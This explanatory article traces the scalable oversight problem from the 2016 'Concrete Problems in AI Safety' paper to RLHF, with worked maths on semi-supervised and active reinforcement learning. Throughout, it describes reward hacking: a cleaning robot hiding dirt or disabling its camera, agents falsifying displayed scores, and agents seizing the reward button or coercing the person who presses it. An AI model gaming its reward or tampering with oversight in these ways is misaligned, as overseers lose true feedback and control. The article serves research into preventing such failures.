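# The scalable oversight experiments proposed in 2016 and the origins of reinforcement learning from human feedback

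## What problem were the 2016 proposals meant to solve?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers show people samples of what the system does, train a separate network to predict which samples people prefer, and then train the system to behave in ways that network predicts people will prefer. AI companies use RLHF on the language models behind chatbots. The method grew partly out of a problem that researchers call scalable oversight, which is how to supervise a system well when people lack the time or money to evaluate all of its work carefully.

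*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out the problem under the name "scalable oversight". Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended harmful behaviour that arises from how people design and train a machine learning system. It sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong. The designer may specify the wrong objective, or may specify the right one and still see the system do damage while it learns or in surroundings that its training did not cover. Scalable oversight falls between these cases, because the designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way of checking it, but cannot practically check it often.

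### The office-cleaning robot

The paper's running example is an imaginary robot that uses ordinary tools to clean up messes in an office. Reinforcement learning is one way to train it. The robot is the agent. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image, and performs an action, such as moving its arm. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, which training adjusts. An episode is one complete run of the task, in this case cleaning one office from start to finish. During the episode, the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing.

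The robot learns by trial and error, without being shown the correct movements. The learning algorithm makes actions that led to high reward more likely next time. Its goal is to maximize reward over the long run, usually written $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. This kind of learning is slow because a single number carries little information. If the robot makes ten thousand movements and then receives one mark for the whole evening's work, it can't tell from the mark which movements earned it, and it needs many more attempts to find out.

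In a video game, the program computes the reward. For a robot that cleans an office, the designer has to decide what the reward should measure. Amodei and colleagues suggest that people really want to know how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking at the result in detail. That judgment is the true reward, which defines how good the robot's work is even if the robot never sees it. A quick look can miss mistakes. For instance, the robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray mobile phone. To check that it did, someone has to go round the office asking people whether they have lost anything, and nobody will do that after each of several thousand practice runs.

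So the designer uses a proxy for the true reward, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. These signals are easier to check and usually agree with the long inspection. But training strengthens whatever policy scores best, and a robot that sweeps the dirt under the rug scores as well on visible dirt as one that carries it out, probably in less time. If the proxy is the dirt that the robot's own camera records, the robot can also score well by disabling the camera.

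A proxy can also be accurate until it is used as a reward. A cleaning robot that has used more bleach has ordinarily cleaned more, so a designer might reward it for using bleach. The robot could then earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, a maxim from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. They use the term "reward hacking" for the general pattern in which an agent collects reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. Other proxies leave out damage. If the reward depends only on visible dirt, the robot loses nothing for breaking a vase on the way to the bin, though a person with a few hours to inspect its work would notice the vase.

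The robot is fictional, but real systems had already behaved this way by 2016. Game-playing agents were winning by exploiting glitches. In an older experiment, a genetic algorithm (a program that breeds designs by variation and selection) was meant to produce a circuit that kept time, but it produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby PC. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" conceded that such failures did little harm in the simple systems of the day, since engineers could catch and correct them in testing. Its concern was with agents that act for longer, in more complicated settings, on rewards that are harder to write down.

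### What it would cost to judge every step

The direct remedy is to drop the proxy and have a person supply the reward, but nobody does this because the labour would cost too much. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training simulated robots and Atari game players on human judgements. The Atari runs lasted 50 million steps, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare two short clips. The table uses these figures in a hypothetical example, assuming four seconds per judgement and the US minimum wage of roughly $7.25 an hour.

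| Share of steps judged | Number of judgements | Hours of work | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 50,000,000 | 55,556 | about $400,000 |
| 1% | 500,000 | 556 | about $4,000 |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 5.6 | about $40 |

One person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 28 years to judge every step of a single training run on one game. Judging 1% of the steps would take fourteen weeks, and judging 0.01% would fit into a working day. Computing power costs little by comparison. Christiano and colleagues put theirs at about $25 a run.

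Faster judging would not help much. The agent in these games takes about 15 steps per second of play, so 50 million steps take about 926 hours. Just watching them at normal speed, without stopping to think, would take a person 23 working weeks. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude before anyone could train such systems on it. The bottom row of the table is four orders of magnitude below the top row.

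Four seconds is only long enough for a glance, though. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, a profile for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, quotes Christiano as saying that a good evaluation could take several hours for a decision the machine made in one second. At three hours apiece, the 5,000 judgements in the last row would take 15,000 hours, or seven and a half working years, and 100 hours of human time would cover only 33 inspections. If evaluating the true reward takes anything like the care needed to judge whether the office is clean, even a tiny share of steps is too many for people to evaluate, and most of the training has to rely on signals that take less human time.

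People also have to supply new judgements for each system whose behaviour is being trained, sometimes several times during training. In image recognition, by contrast, people can label a collection of pictures once and use it to train any number of models. *Efficient feedback*, an essay by Christiano on Arbital, gives two reasons why this does not work for behaviour. First, when a system can produce an enormous range of outputs, people must judge the ones it actually produces, and those change as it learns. Second, a system that interacts with its surroundings helps create the situations it faces. Christiano's example is a program that answers questions. Its peculiar errors may lead users to reply with long, explicit corrections that are rare in ordinary conversation, so recorded human dialogue would not prepare it for them.

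Human review can cause delays as well as cost money. An agent that needs a reviewer's approval before a risky action must wait for it, and Amodei and colleagues noted that an exploring robot might act too often or too fast for a person to check each move.

The 2016 proposals treated human attention as a fixed resource and looked for better ways to use it. A learner might check the true reward occasionally and a proxy often, using the true reward to learn when the proxy is reliable. In one version, called semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent sees its reward on only a small share of episodes or steps. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, credits the scalable oversight literature with the idea that supervision is a costly resource to ration.

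Amodei and colleagues also hoped that rare but reliable inspection would discourage concealment. An agent that can seldom see its true reward does best to keep more easily obtained signals informative, so that it can use them to predict that reward. If it hides a mess under the rug, the user's reaction no longer reflects the true reward, and the agent can't use that reaction as a guide.

### Judgement that is expensive and judgement that is out of reach

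That hope depends on the inspector finding the mess. In the office this is a safe assumption, since a patient person with three hours will look under the rug. But a person can study some other kinds of work for an afternoon and still misjudge them. "Scalable oversight" now covers both work that is slow to check and work that people can misjudge even after careful study. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes both, observing that human supervision scales badly when an agent acts faster than people can review its work, or acts outside the reviewer's expertise.

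Kumar uses chess to illustrate each. An amateur who looks at a stronger player's move for a few minutes will not understand it, but can work through the alternatives in a few hours. In that case the amateur can judge the move, but only slowly. Against a computer that has mastered the game, the amateur may criticise a move and only later discover that it was correct. Using the amateur's time more efficiently does not solve this second problem, because it reduces the number of judgements without making any of them more accurate, and a system that trains on wrong judgements learns the wrong thing however few it needs. For such cases Christiano separately proposed letting evaluators use other AI systems to help them.

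Much of the later literature concerns this second situation. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most skills a task requires, and cite the 2016 paper when they introduce the term. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) attributes much the same question directly to the 2016 paper. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* defines the term as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, and no longer mentions a human overseer in the definition.

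Some authors use both meanings. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites the 2016 paper both as a warning about AI output beyond human comprehension and as a paper on making good use of limited human oversight. The 2016 paper's text supports the second description. Its abstract describes the problem as an objective "too expensive to evaluate frequently", and a patient person could check all of its examples.

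The line between the two is less firm than it appears in the chess example. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (Shlegeris, 2024) argues that the more central case in practice is the one where evaluation takes too much effort. For example, when an AI system submits a change to a large code base, reviewers have to decide whether the change is good and whether it opens a security hole. They could probably tell if they had enough days to study the code, the tests and the record of what the system did. But the system submits too many changes for them to spend days on each, and the less effort they put into a change, the more obvious a flaw has to be for them to catch it.

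Shlegeris grants that if a flaw is so subtle that finding it would take the whole project's budget, it makes no difference whether people could have found it with unlimited resources. But he doubts that the first really dangerous systems will be that far ahead of people. He thinks a developer who spent the entire budget examining one harmful action by such a system would most likely recognize it as harmful, while a reviewer with only a few minutes could easily miss it.

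The design of an experiment by Bowman and colleagues partly supports him. They needed tasks that people could not do reliably alone, and they created one by limiting the time. Participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. With half an hour, they would have been competent judges. The other task used exam questions, many of them from specialist subjects, and an extra half hour would help much less with a subject the participant had never studied.

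The amount of AI work to review has also become a practical problem. Bodkin and colleagues report that, by the companies' own accounts, AI writes at least three quarters of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They expect the volume of such work to overwhelm human reviewers long before it becomes too difficult for an expert to understand. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that output rose while human review comments per line of code fell. This trend fits their argument, though comments are a rough measure of attention because a reviewer can read closely and write nothing.

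The experiments that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016 address the problem of training an agent when evaluating its behaviour takes too much time or money to do often. In most of them, a program computes the true reward, such as the score of an Atari game, and the experimenter withholds it from the agent most of the time. Because these rewards are correct by construction, an agent that learned well from a tenth of the usual number would show that a few sound judgements can be enough, but would reveal nothing about the effect of mistaken ones. Even the most ambitious proposed test, in which a person might supply the rewards for a walking robot, concerns a skill that almost anyone can judge by watching.

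## Which experiments were proposed in 2016?

Many machine learning researchers in 2016 wondered how much safety research was possible yet. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), a post announcing the paper by Amodei and colleagues, mentions this doubt and describes scalable oversight as the question of whether an agent can efficiently achieve goals when feedback is very expensive. Researchers could test this through the proposed experiments with tools they already had. The post adds that some of the paper's problems were already being added to OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test tasks.

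### Learning when most rewards are hidden

Amodei and colleagues built most of the experiments on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes or steps. The experimenter still scores the agent on the reward from all episodes, whether or not the agent saw it. In a footnote, they acknowledge that this part of the paper draws heavily on an informal essay that coauthor Paul Christiano had published in May 2016.

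An episode is labelled if the agent sees its reward. An unlabelled episode still contains a lot of information, because the agent has a full record of what it observed, what it did and what happened next, and is missing only the reward.

In the random form of the problem, the reward is visible on a random subset of episodes or steps. In the active form, which Amodei and colleagues found more interesting, the agent requests the rewards that would teach it most. They also allow for cases in between. Kumar illustrates the active form with an example from Christiano, in which a phone interrupts its owner's call to alert him to a calendar event. The phone has never done anything like this before, so it can't tell whether the interruption was good. It sends a record of the decision to an evaluator, who asks the owner how he felt about it. It sends no records of the thousands of routine alerts whose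 value it can already predict.

Amodei and colleagues use the simplest learner as a baseline. It ignores the unlabelled episodes and runs an ordinary algorithm on the labelled ones, and they expect it to learn very slowly. If a task takes 2,000 labelled episodes to learn and one episode in ten has a label, the baseline needs 20,000 episodes in total. The aim is to use the unlabelled episodes to learn almost as quickly and robustly as if every episode had a label.

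In the active form, a learner should limit both its feedback requests and its total training time. One way to combine these goals is to minimise $N + cF$, where $N$ is the number of episodes, $F$ is the number of labels, and $c$ is the weight of a label relative to an episode. Later work includes a similar penalty for feedback in the problem itself. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) studies an agent that must accept a penalty to observe reward information. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of a clinical trial, where the rewards are patient outcomes and measuring them requires expensive medical tests.

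The table compares three hypothetical runs at a price of 1,000 units per label.

| Training run | Episodes ($N$) | Labels ($F$) | Cost ($N + 1000F$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every episode labelled | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,002,000 |
| 10% labelled, the rest ignored | 20,000 | 2,000 | 2,020,000 |
| 1% labelled, the rest used | 10,000 | 100 | 110,000 |

The baseline needs as many labels as the fully labelled run and ten times as many episodes. The last run takes five times as many episodes as the fully labelled run, but if each label counts as 1,000 episodes, its total is about one eighteenth as large. It stays smaller as long as a label counts as more than about four episodes. The figure of 1,000 is probably low for labels that require careful inspection. Three hours of work at the US minimum wage costs about $22, nearly as much as the computing for an entire Atari run.

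### From a balancing pole to a walking robot

Amodei and colleagues arranged their experiments in order of difficulty. The easiest use basic control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart (known as cartpole) or swinging a pendulum upright. They test whether an agent that receives its reward on a random 10% of episodes can learn nearly as quickly as one that receives it on every episode. The baseline would take about ten times as many episodes, so results can range from a tenfold slowdown to none. Amodei and colleagues thought success quite likely because the reward in these tasks is very simple. For example, a cartpole agent should need only a few labelled episodes to learn that a fallen pole is bad.

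The next proposed experiment uses Atari games. An agent learning one of these games normally receives its points directly from the program, as numbers. In this experiment, the program would supply only a small number of these direct rewards, and the agent would have to learn mostly from the score displayed on the screen. It would first have to discover that the digits in the corner, unlike other patterns of pixels, track its reward. It could then use them on frames where the program supplies no reward. Like visible dirt for the cleaning robot, the displayed score is a proxy that the agent can check at any time, and the few direct rewards show how far to trust it.

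A harder version also removes the displayed score, so the agent has to learn from a handful of requests. For instance, it might ask how many points it earned on the frame where an enemy ship blew up, and then how many it earned for a bigger ship. In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at rows of descending aliens, a few well-chosen frames might reveal the whole reward structure. The agent could then learn to play almost without supervision. This is harder than the cartpole task because the agent has to recognise that an explosion is worth asking about before it knows that explosions earn points.

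Amodei and colleagues suggested following the Atari experiments with a task that has a much more complex reward, such as robot locomotion or industrial control, in simulation or preferably in the real world. If learning had become efficient enough by then, a person could supply the rewards directly. The earlier experiments would therefore help show whether this last one was feasible. Amodei and colleagues also expected a good method to help reinforcement learning in general, apart from any benefit to safety.

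### Scores the agent can falsify

Several variations on the Atari task add features of the oversight problem that a plain video game lacks. In one, the agent can change the displayed score without changing the real one. An agent that has learned only to increase the displayed score will tamper with it, while an agent that has learned when the display is a valid guide to its reward will recognize that tampering makes it invalid and will keep playing the game.

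In this experiment, the agent gets direct evidence against tampering only when an episode in which it tampers is labeled with the true reward. If the program labels a random 1% of episodes and the agent tampers in 1% of episodes, only about one episode in 10,000 will provide that evidence. An agent that can request labels could get it much sooner by asking about the first episode in which the score jumped for no visible reason.

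Elsewhere in the paper, Amodei and colleagues proposed testing for reward hacking with more realistic versions of the "delusion box". This device, from earlier theoretical work, lets an agent distort its own perceptions so that it appears to be receiving high reward. They wanted the distortion to arise naturally from the environment. For example, in a detailed enough physics simulation, an agent might learn to alter the light waves near its own camera.

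In another variation, the agent must take a special action, such as pausing the game, to see its score. Pausing earns no points, so the agent has to learn that seeing its score is worth the interruption. An office robot faces the same choice when it decides whether to stop and ask someone if the room looks clean.

A further variation has the agent learn a sequence of rougher and rougher approximations to the true reward. In a game, it might use the displayed score to learn which sounds go with gaining or losing points, and then use the sounds to guide its play. The office robot's sequence would start with a detailed human evaluation. From a few of these it could learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result well, and from many such answers it could learn that a check for visible dirt is even easier and nearly as good. Each evaluation in the sequence takes more effort than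 the one after it and is used to correct its mistakes. Amodei and colleagues hoped that a robot could learn a good cleaning policy this way from an extremely small number of detailed evaluations. However, errors can pass down the sequence. If people say the room is clean whenever the floor is clear, the robot will learn to clear the floor, and only the detailed evaluations can reveal where it put the mess.

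### How an agent could use its unlabelled episodes

Amodei and colleagues sketched four kinds of algorithm without testing any of them. Two concern the way an agent learns about its surroundings. Many algorithms keep an estimate of how much reward will follow from each situation, called its value, and improve it with the Bellman update

$$V(s) \leftarrow r + \gamma V(s'),$$

where $s$ is the current situation, $s'$ is the one that comes next, $r$ is the reward in between and $\gamma$ is the discount. An unlabelled episode has no $r$, but it does show which situations lead to which others. Once the agent learns from a label that one situation is good, it can use those recorded transitions to raise the value of the situations that lead there. Other agents learn an explicit model of what each action does and plan with it. For them, an unlabelled episode is as useful as a labelled one for learning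 that a pushed vase falls over. They need labels only to learn that people mind.

In one of the other two proposals, the agent trains a model to predict the reward from what happened in an episode or a step, and uses the predictions to fill in missing rewards. The other adds active learning, in which the agent identifies salient events and requests their rewards. Amodei and colleagues thought reward prediction was eminently feasible because many existing algorithms already trained something similar. For example, policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly towards actions that earned more than expected, often include a network that estimates the expected reward.

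The obvious risk is that the reward model is wrong. A model that has learned to look for visible dirt will overrate every episode in which the robot swept the dirt under the rug. Amodei and colleagues said that the agent should give predicted rewards some appropriate weighting, to reflect its lower confidence in them, but didn't say how. One answer comes from statistics. Suppose an agent runs $N$ episodes with a fixed policy, and the experimenter reveals the true reward $R_i$ on a random set $L$ of $n$ of them. Let $\hat r_i$ be the predicted reward for episode $i$. The agent can estimate its average true reward as

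$$\hat J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat r_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in L}\left(R_i-\hat r_i\right).$$

The first part is the average prediction over all episodes, and the second is the average error on the labelled ones. If the model predicts an average of 80 points, but the labelled episodes are worth on average 15 points less than it predicted, the corrected estimate is 65.

The correction works however biased the model is. Because the labelled episodes are chosen at random, the expected error on them equals the expected error on all episodes, which is $\mathbb{E}[R]-\mathbb{E}[\hat r]$. Adding $\mathbb{E}[\hat r]$ gives $\mathbb{E}[R]$, the true average.

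The model's quality matters for how much the estimate varies by chance. If the episodes are independent, its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat J)=\frac{\sigma_R^2}{N}+\sigma_e^2\left(\frac1n-\frac1N\right),$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and $\sigma_e$ is that of the prediction errors. The first term would remain even if every episode had a label. The second is the price of the missing labels, and it depends on how much the errors vary, however much the rewards do.

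Suppose 100 of 10,000 episodes are labelled, rewards have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. A plain average of the 100 labels has a standard error of 2 points. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.54 points, which a plain average would need almost 1,400 labels to match. If the model is always wrong by the same amount, the correction removes the error exactly.

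In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) develop the general theory of such estimates and note that survey statisticians already knew this one as the difference estimator. Their version averages the predictions over the unlabelled cases only, which makes little difference when the great majority of cases are unlabelled. A poor model can make the estimate less precise. If the errors in the example had a standard deviation of 30 points, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of about 3, and the agent would do better to ignore the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version with an adjustable weight on the predictions. A weight of zero gives the plain average of the labels, and a suitable weight gives an estimate whose variance is no higher than that of the plain average.

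Correcting the average reward is not enough for training, because adding the same 15-point correction to every episode does not change which behaviour looks best. For each episode, a policy gradient method computes the direction $g_i$ in which to adjust the policy to make that episode's actions more likely, and then averages $R_i g_i$. The agent can correct this average in the same way, by adding the mean of $(R_i-\hat r_i)g_i$ over the labelled episodes to the mean of $\hat r_i g_i$ over all episodes. As long as some of the episodes with hidden dirt are labelled, this correction makes the policy less likely to hide dirt under the rug.

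The method has conditions that are awkward for reinforcement learning. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume a predictor trained on separate data, because a model trained on the same 100 labels may have memorised them and would then look more accurate than it is. Some labels must therefore go to training the model and others to correcting it. The agent must also request labels at random, or the experimenter must weight each label by how unlikely the agent was to request it. Otherwise, an agent that asks only about its strangest episodes will find unusually large errors, and their average will misrepresent the other episodes. Finally, the correction applies to the policy that produced the episodes. Once training has changed that policy, old errors are a poor guide to new ones, so the agent needs fresh labels.

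### Would the agent leave the reward button alone?

If a person rewards the office robot by pressing a button, ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior leads to presses, and a capable robot could get more of them by taking the button than by cleaning. Amodei and colleagues discuss this problem as a form of reward hacking. The reward always has to be computed somewhere, such as in a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent that can act broadly enough could interfere with it. They were particularly concerned about cases where a person helps determine the reward, because the agent might gain by coercing or harming that person.

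Semi-supervised reinforcement learning might solve this problem, for the same reason that Amodei and colleagues expected the robot not to hide messes under the rug.

1. The agent's objective is the true reward of every episode, meaning the result of a careful evaluation, and it sees that result for only a few episodes.
2. The button works in every episode, but a press does not add to the true reward. It is useful to the agent only as evidence of what a careful evaluation would find.
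3. If the robot presses the button itself, a careful evaluator who examines the episode will give it a low reward.
4. The agent learns this, either from labelled episodes of that kind or by generalising from similar ones.

The agent therefore expects to lose by pressing the button itself. It would also lose a source of information, because its own presses don't show how well it cleaned. So it should leave the button alone and even prefer that the person keep using it honestly.

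The third premise holds only if the evaluation detects deception. If the robot can press the button and leave no trace, the evaluator will give that episode a high reward, and the agent will learn from a supposedly true label that pressing the button is good. People sometimes misjudge what they see, and labeling fewer episodes or choosing them more carefully doesn't help with that.

The first premise requires that the agent be unable to alter the careful evaluation. That evaluation also reaches the agent as a number, over some channel. If the agent can change the number, the channel is another reward button, and adding a still more careful evaluation above it would only create the same problem again. If the agent can tell in advance which episodes the experimenter will evaluate, it could also learn to clean properly in those episodes and press the button in the others. The experimenter could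 prevent this by choosing episodes at random after they end.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) examined the idea of reward as evidence mathematically in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, each state of the world has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and the two differ in a few corrupt states. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. The paper compares an agent that maximises observed reward with one that maximises expected true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence about the true reward.

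Both agents can fail almost completely. Everitt and colleagues constructed cases in which each agent's long-run reward per step is $1-1/m$ lower than that of an agent that knows the truth, where $m$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, the loss is 0.99 out of a possible 1. This can happen even when only two states are actually corrupt, high rewards are plentiful and the agent can never get trapped. The agent that treats reward as evidence has no incentive to fool itself, but it can learn about the shower only by standing in it, where the sensor is broken, so it can't tell a corrupt state from a very good one.

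The result changes if the agent can learn about a state while in a different one. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can learn the true reward of every state in a finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be uncorrupted or from more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the largest number of states that could be corrupt. In the second case, the agent takes a majority vote. The researchers judged that semi-supervised reinforcement learning could realistically meet the first condition, since a supervisor might evaluate any situation after the agent has returned to a lab where its sensors are known to work.

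Their proof therefore supports the reward-button argument only if the agent uses reward as evidence and also receives trustworthy evaluations by a route it has not corrupted. The proof also assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so it does not cover a robot that seizes the button and never gives it back. It deals with faulty sensors, but Everitt and colleagues note that a supervisor's evaluations may themselves contain systematic errors, which they say probably call for different assumptions.

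### Distant supervision and hierarchical reinforcement learning

Amodei and colleagues described two other ways to train agents with limited oversight. One is distant supervision, in which people give rough information about many decisions at once instead of evaluating a few of them precisely. Researchers had used this mainly on text. In one method, the user gives the system a statistic about the whole collection, for instance that sentences contain at least one noun on average. In a system called DeepDive, users write rules that each produce many unreliable labels. An equivalent hint for the cleaning robot might be that people in a typical office lose one phone a month, so a robot that throws away ten is making mistakes. These methods are hard to apply to agents because they generally assume independent examples from an unchanging source, while an agent's actions affect what it sees next.

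Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the work among several agents. A top-level agent makes a few broad decisions, such as which room to clean next, and delegates each to a sub-agent, which may delegate parts of it in turn. Only the agents at the bottom move the robot's arms and wheels. The top-level agent can learn from very rare rewards because it makes so few decisions. Each agent that delegates frequently rewards its sub-agents for completing their tasks, so they can practise constantly without human attention.

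Those frequent rewards are proxies too. Amodei and colleagues point out in a footnote that a sub-agent may do things that don't serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as the top-level agent may do things that don't serve the person's. A sub-agent rewarded for reporting a clean kitchen could learn to send the report without cleaning, so the top-level agent would need a way to oversee it.

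## What happened when agents had to learn from rare or paid-for rewards?

By the end of 2016, two groups had run experiments with agents that could not always see their reward. One group subtracted a penalty from the agent's total reward each time it asked to see a reward. The other showed the agent its reward in some settings and then tested it in harder ones. Researchers later built versions of two of the proposed Atari variations, one in which the agent can falsify its score and one in which it must take an action to see its score. All of this work used numerical rewards, and a program computed them in nearly all of it.

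### Paying to see each reward

Krueger, Leike, Evans and Salvatier presented *Active Reinforcement Learning* at a workshop in 2016. At each step, their agent chooses an action and decides whether to pay a fixed cost $c$ to see the reward. Its objective is the total reward, including rewards it never saw, minus the costs it paid.

The simplest case is a multi-armed bandit, which resembles a row of slot machines. Each machine, or arm, pays out at random around its own average, and the agent has $n$ pulls. The paper measures performance by expected regret:

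$$\text{Regret}_n=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\mu^*-R_t+cQ_t\right)\right]$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average payout of the best arm, $R_t$ is the reward from pull $t$, and $Q_t$ is 1 if the agent paid to see that reward and 0 if it didn't. Regret therefore includes what the agent loses by pulling worse arms and what it pays to see rewards.

In an ordinary bandit, where observing rewards is free, a good algorithm has worst-case regret proportional to $n^{1/2}$. With a query cost, the best possible rate is $n^{2/3}$. The difference comes from arms that are almost equally good. If two arms differ by $\Delta$, it takes roughly $1/\Delta^2$ observations to tell them apart. When observations are free, each pull of the worse arm loses only $\Delta$, so an agent loses about $\Delta \times 1/\Delta^2 = 1/\Delta$ while finding the better one. An agent that never finds it can lose $n\Delta$. The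 worst gap makes these two losses equal, which happens at $\Delta = n^{-1/2}$ and gives a regret of about $n^{1/2}$.

When the agent has to pay, each observation costs $c$ however close the arms are, so finding the better arm costs about $c/\Delta^2$. Setting that equal to $n\Delta$ gives $\Delta=(c/n)^{1/3}$ and a regret of about $c^{1/3}n^{2/3}$. For a million pulls at a cost of 1, the regret is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 when observations are free, ignoring constant factors. The regret per pull still shrinks as $n$ grows, so the agent learns, but more slowly.

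The best strategy in such a bandit is to pay for queries for a while and then stop for good. A pull without a query teaches the agent nothing and leaves one fewer pull in which to use anything it might learn, so if a query isn't worth its price now, it won't be later.

Deciding when to stop querying is much harder. An agent stops too early if it follows the natural rule of querying only when the next observation is expected to improve its choices by more than $c$. Suppose one arm has succeeded on 7 of 10 observed pulls and another on 5 of 10. One more success would raise the second arm's record only to 6 of 11, or 55%, and one more failure would lower the first arm's only to 7 of 11, or 64%. Neither result would change which arm the agent chooses, so the rule assigns each observation a value of zero. Yet seven successes in a row would put the second arm ahead, at 12 of 17. The rule misses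 the value of such a series because it evaluates each query separately.

An exact calculation would avoid this, but the number of situations it has to consider grows as $n^{2K}$ for $n$ pulls of $K$ arms that each either pay out or don't. Six arms and 10,000 pulls give about $10^{48}$. Krueger and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb instead. The agent estimates how many queries in a row could bring the second-best arm level with the best, then compares their total cost with what it expects to lose by committing to the current best arm now. In tests over 10,000 pulls, with query costs of 2 and 50, this rule was never quite the best method, but it held up better than the alternatives when the cost changed.

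### Rewards that are not worth knowing

In tasks with a sequence of states, an agent can sometimes look ahead and avoid paying to see rewards that wouldn't affect its choices. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so a player gains nothing by learning how good that position is. The same is true of any state the agent will pass through whatever it does. The agent can identify these states without paying, because it sees where its actions lead even when it doesn't see the reward.

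Krueger and colleagues tested this on a "long-Y" task, a corridor of states that divides only at the end, where the agent should query just the two states at the tips. They also used a chain of ten states with a reward only at the far end. They ran both tasks for 4,096 episodes at query costs of 1 and 10. One group of algorithms estimated, separately for each state, the value of knowing its reward. Another simulated how well different numbers of queries would work, then chose a single number to use in every state.

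The state-by-state algorithms did better on the long-Y, where they made no queries in the corridor. On the chain, they earned more reward than the others but fell behind once query costs were subtracted. At the high query cost, an agent that never queried rewards did remarkably well on the chain. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of the task and the agent's optimistic initial beliefs about rewards. They also warned against treating the results as a rigorous evaluation of the algorithms. Still, the chain shows why a test of feedback with query costs needs to include an agent that makes no queries, since the cost of gathering useful information can exceed its benefit.

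The setup in *Active Reinforcement Learning* also differs from the proposed Atari game, in which the agent asks about events it has already seen. Here the agent must decide whether to pay to see its reward before it sees what its action did, and it cannot ask about past events. It also gets its answer immediately, which would require a human evaluator to be always available.

### Searching through possible futures

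Most of the standard ways to explore fail when an agent must pay to see its rewards. Schulze and Evans illustrate this with an optimistic agent, which assumes that anything uncertain is as good as it could plausibly be and then plans as if it knew this. Because an agent that knows the rewards has no reason to pay to see them, the optimistic agent never asks and never learns. An agent that learns the value of each action by trial and error does no better, because asking always looks worse than taking the same action without asking, by exactly the price of the query.

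The researchers then tried tree search. Before each real action, the agent repeatedly draws a possible world from its current beliefs and simulates a sequence of actions in it, then averages the results. With enough simulations, this method approaches the best possible balance between querying rewards and acting, but an existing version almost never queried when run with a practical number of simulations. Its simulations ended with a crude policy that ignored what simulated queries revealed, so queries appeared to have a cost but no benefit. The crude policy could improve only from real queries, and the agent made hardly any.

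Schulze and Evans let the policy learn inside each simulation, and averaged several runs before judging an option. They tested this improved search on two arms that gave a reward with probability 0.2 and 0.8, where each query subtracted 0.5 from the agent's total reward. Always pulling the better arm earns an average of 0.3 more per pull than choosing at random, so an agent makes up for three queries in five pulls. In games of more than 15 pulls, the improved search came close to the score of a perfect player that had made three queries. The older version did little better than chance.

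They then compared it with two simpler methods. One asks about each action the first $N$ times the agent tries it, and the other adapts the rule of thumb from the bandit experiments. In the "late fork", the agent's only choice comes at the end, as in the long-Y. In the "early fork", it comes at the start and every later reward matters. The maximum score on a fork task equals the number of episodes. The table gives mean scores, using the larger version of each fork.

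| Task | Tree search | Ask the first $N$ times | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random tasks | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late fork, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| Early fork, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Late fork, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 45.2 | 42.1 |
| Early fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

Tree search performed best on the random tasks and the shorter forks, but the simplest method performed best on both longer forks. With more episodes, an agent has more time to benefit from asking questions indiscriminately. The search also gets harder, because 50 episodes of the early fork take 250 steps, and the agent had no extra simulations to explore them. Schulze and Evans note that the simple method suited their tasks because the rewards were all about equally noisy. If some rewards varied far more than others, a fixed $N$ would be too small for some actions and wasteful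 for others. The random tasks had only five states and three actions each. Tree search already struggled with the larger tasks in the study, so it was far from being able to choose its own labels in Space Invaders.

### Rewards in the laboratory but not outside

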